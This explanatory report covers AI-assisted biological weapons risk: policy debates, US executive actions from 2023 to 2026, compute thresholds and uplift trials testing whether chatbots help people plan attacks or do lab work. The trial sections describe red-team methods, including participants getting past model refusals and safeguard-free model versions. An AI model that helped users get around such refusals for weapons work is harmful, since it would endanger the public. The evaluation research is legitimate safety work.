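Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who also took part in the December forum, argued the opposing case in a letter to his readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He accepted that AI would make building a biological weapon more efficient, "just like a web search engine or text processor would", but he had seen no evidence that it would make a huge difference to the whole process. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which implies that speeding up one part of a task can't save more time than that part takes. If AI eliminated a step that takes 10% of the effort, 90% of the effort would remain.

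This is correct about effort, but an attacker with plenty of time may still fail because a single step is beyond them. Someone with a 90% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 5% chance of completing a tenth would finish the whole plan about 2% of the time. An adviser who raised the tenth step to 90% would raise the overall chance to about 35%, even if that step took only an afternoon. If the hard step is manual skill at the bench, though, an adviser who only helps with the reading would change very little. The disagreement is about which steps stop people, and in 2023 neither side had good evidence on that. Ng thought that AI might matter more if it exposed specialised procedures that were not publicly known, and said there would then be a case for leaving such data out of training.

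He also worried that regulators might stifle open-source development in the name of safety, and that heavy lobbying could produce rules that suited established companies. The argument was mostly about open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters, so the developer no longer controls how people use them.

People also used the risk of biological weapons as an argument against open models. Semafor noted in November 2023 that officials and companies had repeatedly cited the danger as a reason for caution about these models, and Amodei had told the Senate that bad actors might repurpose powerful ones. The argument had a factual basis, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, although companies that sell access to closed models benefit from saying so. Meta and IBM, which launched a group to promote open-source AI that December, also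 had commercial interests.

Ng and the people he disagreed with did agree that suppliers should screen their customers more rigorously. Ng wanted this from companies that manufacture biological organisms, and Esvelt asked for much the same from sellers of DNA.

### Who shaped the agenda?

Some critics thought a small group of funders had pushed the subject up the agenda. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced much of the advice to Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing catastrophes.

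In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. By October 2023, each of the three senators leading Senator Chuck Schumer's work on AI had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House and became a trustee of Anthropic that September. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had been an early investor in Anthropic.

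Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network would distract lawmakers from bias, privacy and copyright, and that licensing AI developers would entrench the largest companies. She also criticised the biological evidence, telling Politico that one study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy contained only information that people could "literally Google". Two biosecurity researchers also said they had seen little or no evidence of a significant increase in risk, but declined to be named because groups linked to effective altruism fund their organisations.

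The people and organisations named in the articles rejected the charge:

- Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the group had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns. He called the idea that money motivated them "misguided", and argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most.
- Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Politico found an earlier description, from August 2022, which said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. The same document said it valued ideological diversity.
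- RAND said that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing its findings, and described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee".
- Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

RAND's influence is fairly well documented. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, demanded an account of RAND's part in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, while RAND's spokesman said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz is writing as a partisan, and he also accuses the administration of planning censorship, but he and RAND agree that RAND contributed to the order.

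None of this shows that the warnings were false, but an official who heard the same concern from a think tank, a Senate aide and an AI company may have been hearing from people whose funding was connected, and should not have counted them as three independent opinions. The network also seems not to have acted as a single lobby. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license advanced AI developers, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

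### How much did the box matter?

The test tubes that Casagrande took to the White House made an impression, but it is much harder to show that they changed a decision. The timing is consistent with an influence, since the companies made their commitments about three months after the reported date of the briefing and the executive order came about six months after it. Amodei also told the Senate that the officials who had heard Anthropic's results "all" found them disquieting, though he was describing reactions to his own company's work.

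However, people in Washington were concerned about the risk before the briefing with the box. White House staff had contacted Ekins about AI and chemical weapons in March 2022. Matheny raised concerns similar to Amodei's with the Senate on 8 March 2023, the month before the briefing. On 19 April, his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott emailed outside policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. The July commitments also cover cyberattacks, bias and labels for AI-generated images, none of which involve synthetic DNA.

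The box most likely made an existing worry vivid for people who were already drafting policy. Historians would need the drafts from before and after the briefing, or an account from the officials who wrote them, to show that it had a larger effect.

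## What has the US executive branch ordered since 2023?

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the AI order to which RAND had contributed. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can use powers that Congress has already granted but can't create new ones, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration has since issued its own policies on AI and on biological research, but none of the published ones requires AI developers to test models for biological dangers or report the results.

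### What companies had to report

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its first example of such a threat was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

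Companies had to report what they were training, who held the trained parameters, how they protected both from intruders, and the results of red-team exercises. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these exercises. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

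This duty gave officials early notice of a dangerous model from its developer, but no power to stop the release, however bad the test results were. It covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a developer that had never tested its model's knowledge of virology had nothing to report.

A model counted as dual-use even if the company sold it with safeguards. This was sensible because safeguards can fail and officials needed to know what the model could do without them.

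### The two compute thresholds

Nobody can know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a stand-in for its abilities. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

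The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second to report them. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach the general threshold and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

A common approximation gives a model's training compute:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model. A token is one unit of training data, such as a single letter of DNA in a genome model. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

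The DNA-generating model Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins puts Evo 2's training compute at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, within about 1% of this estimate. That is about 22 times the biological threshold and about a forty-fifth of the general one. Hopkins describes Evo 2 as the largest biological model of its time, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered any biological model then available.

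It is less clear that anyone would have had to report Evo 2. Its developers released it in February 2025, a month after Trump cancelled the order. While the order was in force, the duty applied to "companies", and only one of the model's three developers, Nvidia, is a company (the others are the Arc Institute and Stanford). The order's definition also required a model to be "trained on broad data" and useful in a wide range of contexts, which may not describe a model trained only on DNA. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), read the rule as covering only models that met both the definition and the technical conditions. But the clause containing the thresholds refers to "any model", so lawyers could have argued that meeting the thresholds was enough.

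### What a compute threshold misses

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. Developers can calculate it before training begins, and officials can apply it without a secret test or a panel of virologists. It also spares small companies, which rarely train models large enough to reach the threshold.

The 2023 thresholds were based on the compute used to train a model, but a model's danger also depends on other things. A large model of crop genomes would have exceeded the threshold even if it posed no threat. A model with seven billion parameters, trained on two trillion letters of carefully chosen virus data, would have used 8.4 × 10²² operations and stayed just below it. Hopkins notes that biological models may have more worrying abilities than much larger general models because of their training data.

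The two thresholds also allowed some models trained partly on biological data to go unreported. For example, a company could have trained a general chatbot with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, using a fifth of them on biological sequences. The biological part alone would have used 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The company would not have had to report the model, because its data was not mainly biological and its total was below 10²⁶.

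The order also leaves a gap for modified models. In an annotated copy of the order published by CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre points out that training a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars, while modifying it afterwards can cost a few hundred. A change that made a model much more dangerous might therefore add almost nothing to the compute used to train it.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If training methods become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train that year would take only a quarter as many two years later and fall below the threshold. To account for this, the order directed the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

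Hopkins proposes that officials consider training data, generality and the ability to work with other programs, as well as compute, when choosing which biological models to evaluate. Officials would probably find more of the dangerous models this way, but someone would have to judge each case, and developers could dispute the judgement.

### The studies and the memorandum

The order also told the Defense Department to hire the National Academies to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, including what might happen if developers trained models on government data about pathogens. The study came out in 2025, after Trump had cancelled the order. The order had required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other agencies had to check whether data they planned to release could help someone make a chemical,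 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also had to start making research grants conditional on the screening of DNA orders.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 180 days to report to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It delivered the report in spring 2024, but at first published only a fact sheet. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, told FedScoop soon afterwards (*DHS official*) that the report concentrated on chemistry and biology because so much of that information is openly available. Research on nuclear weapons is often on closed or classified systems, and the Energy Department was studying it separately.

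Callahan repeated others' comparison of ChatGPT to having "an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder", and said it might come to resemble a graduate student. That is below the postdoctoral level that one of Casagrande's testers had reported in 2023. She thought the danger was mostly limited to information on a screen for now, and that the risk of someone turning it into something physical was perhaps three to five years away, or between 2027 and 2029. Amodei had expected models to be able to fill in the missing steps by 2026. The forecasts are compatible, because a model may be able to explain a step before anyone can carry it out with its help.

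The order had asked DHS to recommend ways of regulating models, including required safety tests. Callahan said her department was "not leading with regulations", because they are reactive and probably address "yesterday's problem". She preferred to use existing laws on exports, foreign investment and intellectual property. She also wanted the owners of specialised biology and chemistry databases, which were not on the open internet, to check who customers were before giving them access.

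Copyright law seems unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. Checks on database customers are more promising because they could keep some expert material from attackers and from companies that train models, while still letting biologists use it. The checks would not affect information that is already public, which Callahan admitted would be very hard to protect.

The fact sheet also raised the problem that companies were testing their models in different ways under the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Callahan said the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

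The last major product of the order was a National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024, about three months after the order's deadline for a draft. The order had asked for a document about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI and respond to adversaries' use of it, so biology was not the memorandum's main subject. According to Hopkins, the memorandum also provided for the government and developers to evaluate frontier models together for national security risks. Trump's policy includes a close equivalent of this provision.

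### What Trump cancelled and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Biden's order had been in force for less than 15 months, and its instruction to collect reports on large models ended with the revocation.

President Trump's first order on biological risk, Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", was issued in May 2025. It called for an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. It also directed the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to replace two Biden policies, one on risky research and one on screening DNA orders. The administration favours the theory that COVID-19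 escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which helps explain why its first order focused on laboratories.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It called for requiring institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders, and for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary assurances. It also asked CAISI, the government's AI testing centre at NIST, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. The plan also encouraged open-weight models.

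Hopkins welcomed most of this, though she was not neutral, since several of the provisions were among her centre's main recommendations. She worried that CAISI might spread its effort over dozens of lesser dangers, and wanted it to prioritise dangers that could cause a pandemic. She also questioned a proposal to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. The data could help researchers discover drugs, but she wanted the programme to exclude or protect data on organisms that might cause a pandemic, so that nobody could train a dangerous model on that data.

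The Action Plan included many measures for federal agencies and the researchers they fund, but no requirements for AI developers, whose participation in the evaluations was voluntary.

### The loss of the White House's specialists

By the end of Biden's term, the White House had up to 30 people working on biosecurity. They coordinated the many agencies that share responsibility for it and advised senior officials on the science. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (August 2026) reports that the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. The few people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

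The White House also removed all staff from its pandemic preparedness office, but revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. The National Security Council closed its health security unit, and reorganisations broke up teams working on biological threats at DHS and in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

Much of this account comes from four anonymous former officials. All four had worked for Biden and three had also worked for Trump, so they are not simply his opponents. A workshop report that April from CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave a similar account. It found that the national system for governing biosecurity had a clear direction two years earlier, but that the government had since stood down several of its institutions, including the central coordinating function at the White House.

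When asked about the cuts, a White House official did not discuss staffing. The official said that Biden's policy on DNA orders was inadequate and technically limited despite all the people assigned to it, and that the administration was strengthening it. The official also called the administration's commitment to dealing with biological risks from AI "clear and ongoing".

The administration set itself a deadline of August 2025 for the replacement but published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Its policy on risky research also took almost 15 months. Such delays would be expected after the government lost most of its specialists, though internal disagreements could also have caused them.

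### The research policy of July 2026

OSTP's policy on risky research, released on 28 July 2026, ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and for certain research abroad. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about each project's possible consequences. This approach should cover AI-designed organisms better than a list could.

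The policy allows "purely computational" research, including the design of novel biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as an organisation in a country the government distrusts, according to the main passage quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Restrictions apply once researchers plan to use a computer design to make or modify a physical agent and the result would be dangerous.

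The policy doesn't forbid a university team with a federal grant from using an AI model to design a more harmful version of a virus. But if the team then asks for money to make the virus, the government should refuse under the policy.

There is a good argument for drawing the line there, since a sequence on a computer can't infect anyone, and a rule against risky computation could also cover a lot of vaccine research. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the federal health preparedness agency, the policy should not impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish their work. But someone who doesn't depend on a federal grant could copy a published design and try to make the virus. The company that receives the DNA order might then be the only remaining check.

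The policy's only commitment on AI is that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, defended the policy as a whole in The Wall Street Journal. He argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and that the government will hold scientists, institutions and funders accountable for reporting them. These principles could apply equally well to companies that build biological AI models, but the policy covers those companies only if they want federal research money.

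### The June 2026 order and what followed

The administration changed its attitude to AI oversight in spring 2026, when a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which doesn't mention biology.

The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models exceed the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

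Trump's order goes further than Biden's in one way, because Biden's gave officials reports about a model but no access to the model itself. But Biden's order made the reports compulsory and put CBRN weapons first among the risks it addressed. Under Trump's order, a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. This exclusion may matter little for general-purpose models, because the most capable ones tend to be good at both. It matters more for specialised biological models, because there is no reason to expect them to be good at hacking.

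The first major result of the June order was also about computer security. *White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026) describes a clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and fix software weaknesses.

The order's 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework fell on 1 August, and three days later the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the details and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. Because the rules are private, outsiders cannot check whether they cover biology.

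The same month, Politico reported that the White House was launching an initiative on biological risks, involving its cybersecurity office and a senior official from the Department of Health and Human Services. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites the report as a sign of growing official interest, but doesn't describe anything the initiative would require of AI companies.

### The September 2026 accord

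On 29 September, Trump signed an agreement with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a board committee oversees all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

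The independent auditor is an advance on the July 2023 commitments, which relied on the companies to arrange their own tests. The accord also says that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt these controls, so it reaches further than the 2023 promise to test. But the four layers don't include publishing results, which the companies had promised to do in 2023. They also set no level of biological ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. A company could therefore release a dangerous model even if an auditor confirmed that it was monitoring the model carefully.

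*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may still gain some legal force. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that regulators or private parties could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it breaks its promises, and that customers could write the same standards into contracts. The accord suggests that turning the controls into law over time may make sense.

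On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The order places no duties on companies, but it gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted that definition, it could change what existing AI laws cover.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the more recent DNA screening policy, of 5 November, places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

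### The administration's defence and its critics

The administration argues that it can manage the danger without slowing American companies down. In the opening section of the June order, it rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry against "any and all threats". Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would use AI to help uphold the Biological Weapons Convention. This could be valuable because the convention has no inspectors. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the idea. Pentagon researchers are using AI to analyse billions of small changes to antibodies and speed up the development of defences against future pandemics.

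The comparison between the Biden and Trump administrations is less one-sided than critics sometimes suggest. Biden's order never required a company to pass a test, and his Department of Homeland Security was reluctant to regulate. Trump's administration kept the idea of joint evaluations with developers and promised stricter enforcement of DNA screening.

Several critics say the administration's resources for biosecurity do not match its statements. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies before the next crisis. Paul Friedrichs,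 a retired Air Force general, said that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He was defending the pandemic office, which he led under Biden, but the loss of staff is not seriously disputed.

Panjabi makes a different criticism, that voluntary safeguards are not enough and the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The June order has such a trigger for hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides when a model crosses a set threshold, though what follows is voluntary. The administration has not published a trigger for biology.

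## Does access to AI measurably raise people's ability to do the work?

People who can use a chatbot do much better on written biology questions and computer tasks than people who have only the internet. It is much less certain that they do better at laboratory work. In the largest laboratory trial, about as many beginners succeeded without AI as with it, but so few succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

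### Attack plans on paper

RAND published the first comparison, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in January 2024. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. RAND used two models from summer 2023, which it did not name.

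Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND then combined the biological and operational scores:

viability = √(biology score × operations score)

An attack needs both biology and operations, so this formula penalises a plan that is strong in only one. A plan that scores 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets about 2.2 overall.

| Average score | Internet only | Internet and chatbot | Difference | p-value |
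|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Overall viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they claim an effect, and all of these results are well above that.

A month before RAND published, Casagrande told the Senate about what appears to be the same study, which his company, Gryphon, had worked on with RAND. He said that the teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", though not the scientific side, and he called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. The published operational scores lean in that direction but don't establish an effect. Teams using one of the two chatbots scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only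 teams, and even that difference had a p-value of 0.14. Casagrande may have seen provisional scores, since the judges revised theirs after discussing the plans.

RAND's conclusion was too strong in the other direction. It announced in a press release that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the results, since the study tested only the ability to write a plan. The study was also very small. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that it could detect only changes of about one point or more on the nine-point scale, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times larger.

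The safeguards on the chatbots also affected the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google. The other refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. RAND therefore learned much less about what the models could have done without safeguards than about how useful they were with them in 2023.

Three extra teams showed how much a team's skills and knowledge affected its plan. Two teams that knew little about biology or chatbots produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans, even though both had a chatbot. A team skilled at getting past safeguards produced the best plan, but the chat logs suggest that it succeeded mainly by reading published research carefully. Its score is also a little generous, because only four judges marked the plan and they did not hold the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores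 by more than half a point on average. No team wrote a plan that the judges considered good enough for an effective attack.

### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

OpenAI published a larger trial later the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of an attack. Graders from Gryphon marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

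On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. In both groups, the answers of people with GPT-4 were also somewhat more complete, but they didn't work noticeably faster. In two of the five stages, the students with GPT-4 reached the level of the experts who had only the internet.

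None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it made. Researchers make this adjustment because a study that tests 20 differences will typically find one that passes the usual test by luck. OpenAI notes that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only difference tested. It also argues that the usual standards are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas someone looking for early signs of a catastrophe should worry more about missing a real effect. That seems right, though a government that acted on every suggestive result would restrict many harmless models.

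OpenAI summed up its findings as "at most a mild uplift". Walsh thought this, too, might be an overstatement. "At most" implies that the trial ruled out anything bigger, but with 25 people in each group it could detect only very large effects, so it could not reliably rule out effects between mild and very large.

The experts may have gained more than the students because of what they knew or because they used a different version of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

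The trial's most useful finding may be that dangerous instructions and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online without AI than OpenAI had expected. Since biological attacks are nevertheless rare, OpenAI concluded that people are more likely to be stopped by a lack of laboratory access and scientific training than by a lack of information.

Gryphon's staff wrote OpenAI's tasks and graded the answers. Two of RAND's eight judges also came from Gryphon, which had run the 2023 red-team exercise. Early evidence on both sides of the argument therefore depended heavily on one firm's view of what an attacker needs to know.

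### A sceptical review and the developers' own trials

By the end of 2024, the sceptics had a good case. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research on chatbots and biological design tools. They found much of it speculative or based on immature and opaque methods, and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked for Cohere, which sells language models, but their criticism of the methods was fair. The MIT classroom exercise had no control group, and the RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to detect a moderate effect.

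The same weakness means the studies can't show that the models are safe either, so the review offers limited reassurance. Peppin and colleagues called for more rigorous research, and their conclusion covered only models that are now at least two years old.

Some of the next evidence came from AI developers, who describe their tests of each major model in a document called a system card. Anthropic ran trials with beginners before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the models notably improved participants' planning for how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, people using it scored about 2.5 times as high on such a plan as people with only the internet. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude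 Opus 4 with stricter protections.

A company that reports uplift makes its own product harder to release, so the finding is more credible than a reassuring one from the same company. But Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. With groups that small, chance alone could easily produce a large difference. Anthropic's trials also tested a written plan, and its early laboratory work was a pilot study with at most ten people.

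### Written tests and computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, ran a longer experiment with several models from the first half of 2025. All 57 participants counted as beginners in biology. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

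With AI, the participants' accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds rose roughly fourfold, from about 0.05 (5/95) to about 0.2 (17/83). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of odds runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

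On a test of practical problems in virology, the beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22%. The beginners with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners generally had ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the beginners did relative to the experts.

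The AI models often scored higher alone than people did using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while beginners using them scored 25%. Some participants evidently ignored or altered correct answers. Beginners who trusted the models more would have scored higher on these tests, but might do worse on tasks where the models are often wrong.

AI made no clear difference to one long virology task, where the average score was 53% with it and 58% without it. The organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, though they also admit that they accidentally left out part of the instructions and that the models refused some requests. If they are right, much of a chatbot's benefit comes from finding the right source, so people who already have that source benefit less.

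Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, because participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and because they were answering test questions for a study. Someone who openly asks for help with an attack may get a different response.

The experiment provides strong evidence that access to AI improves people's performance on written tests. But participants can succeed on such a test by submitting what the model wrote, while in a laboratory they would also have to carry out the steps it describes.

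### Beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether access to AI makes novices better at laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content.

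The work used a harmless virus to model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

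The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is extremely fragile. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the AI group would have come out ahead. The researchers express the comparison as a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

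(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval around 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, making no difference, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for far more successes. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, or roughly 14 and 31 people. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

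The trial's summary claim that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore stronger than the main result supports. But the trial does make the very large effects some people feared look unlikely for those models and users.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The other measures give some reason to think AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. That difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). On average, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

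Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success at growing cells was statistically significant, at 80% against 63%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The researchers also tested several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

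They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This matters because an attacker who gets further in eight weeks might succeed with more time. But the 22 results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

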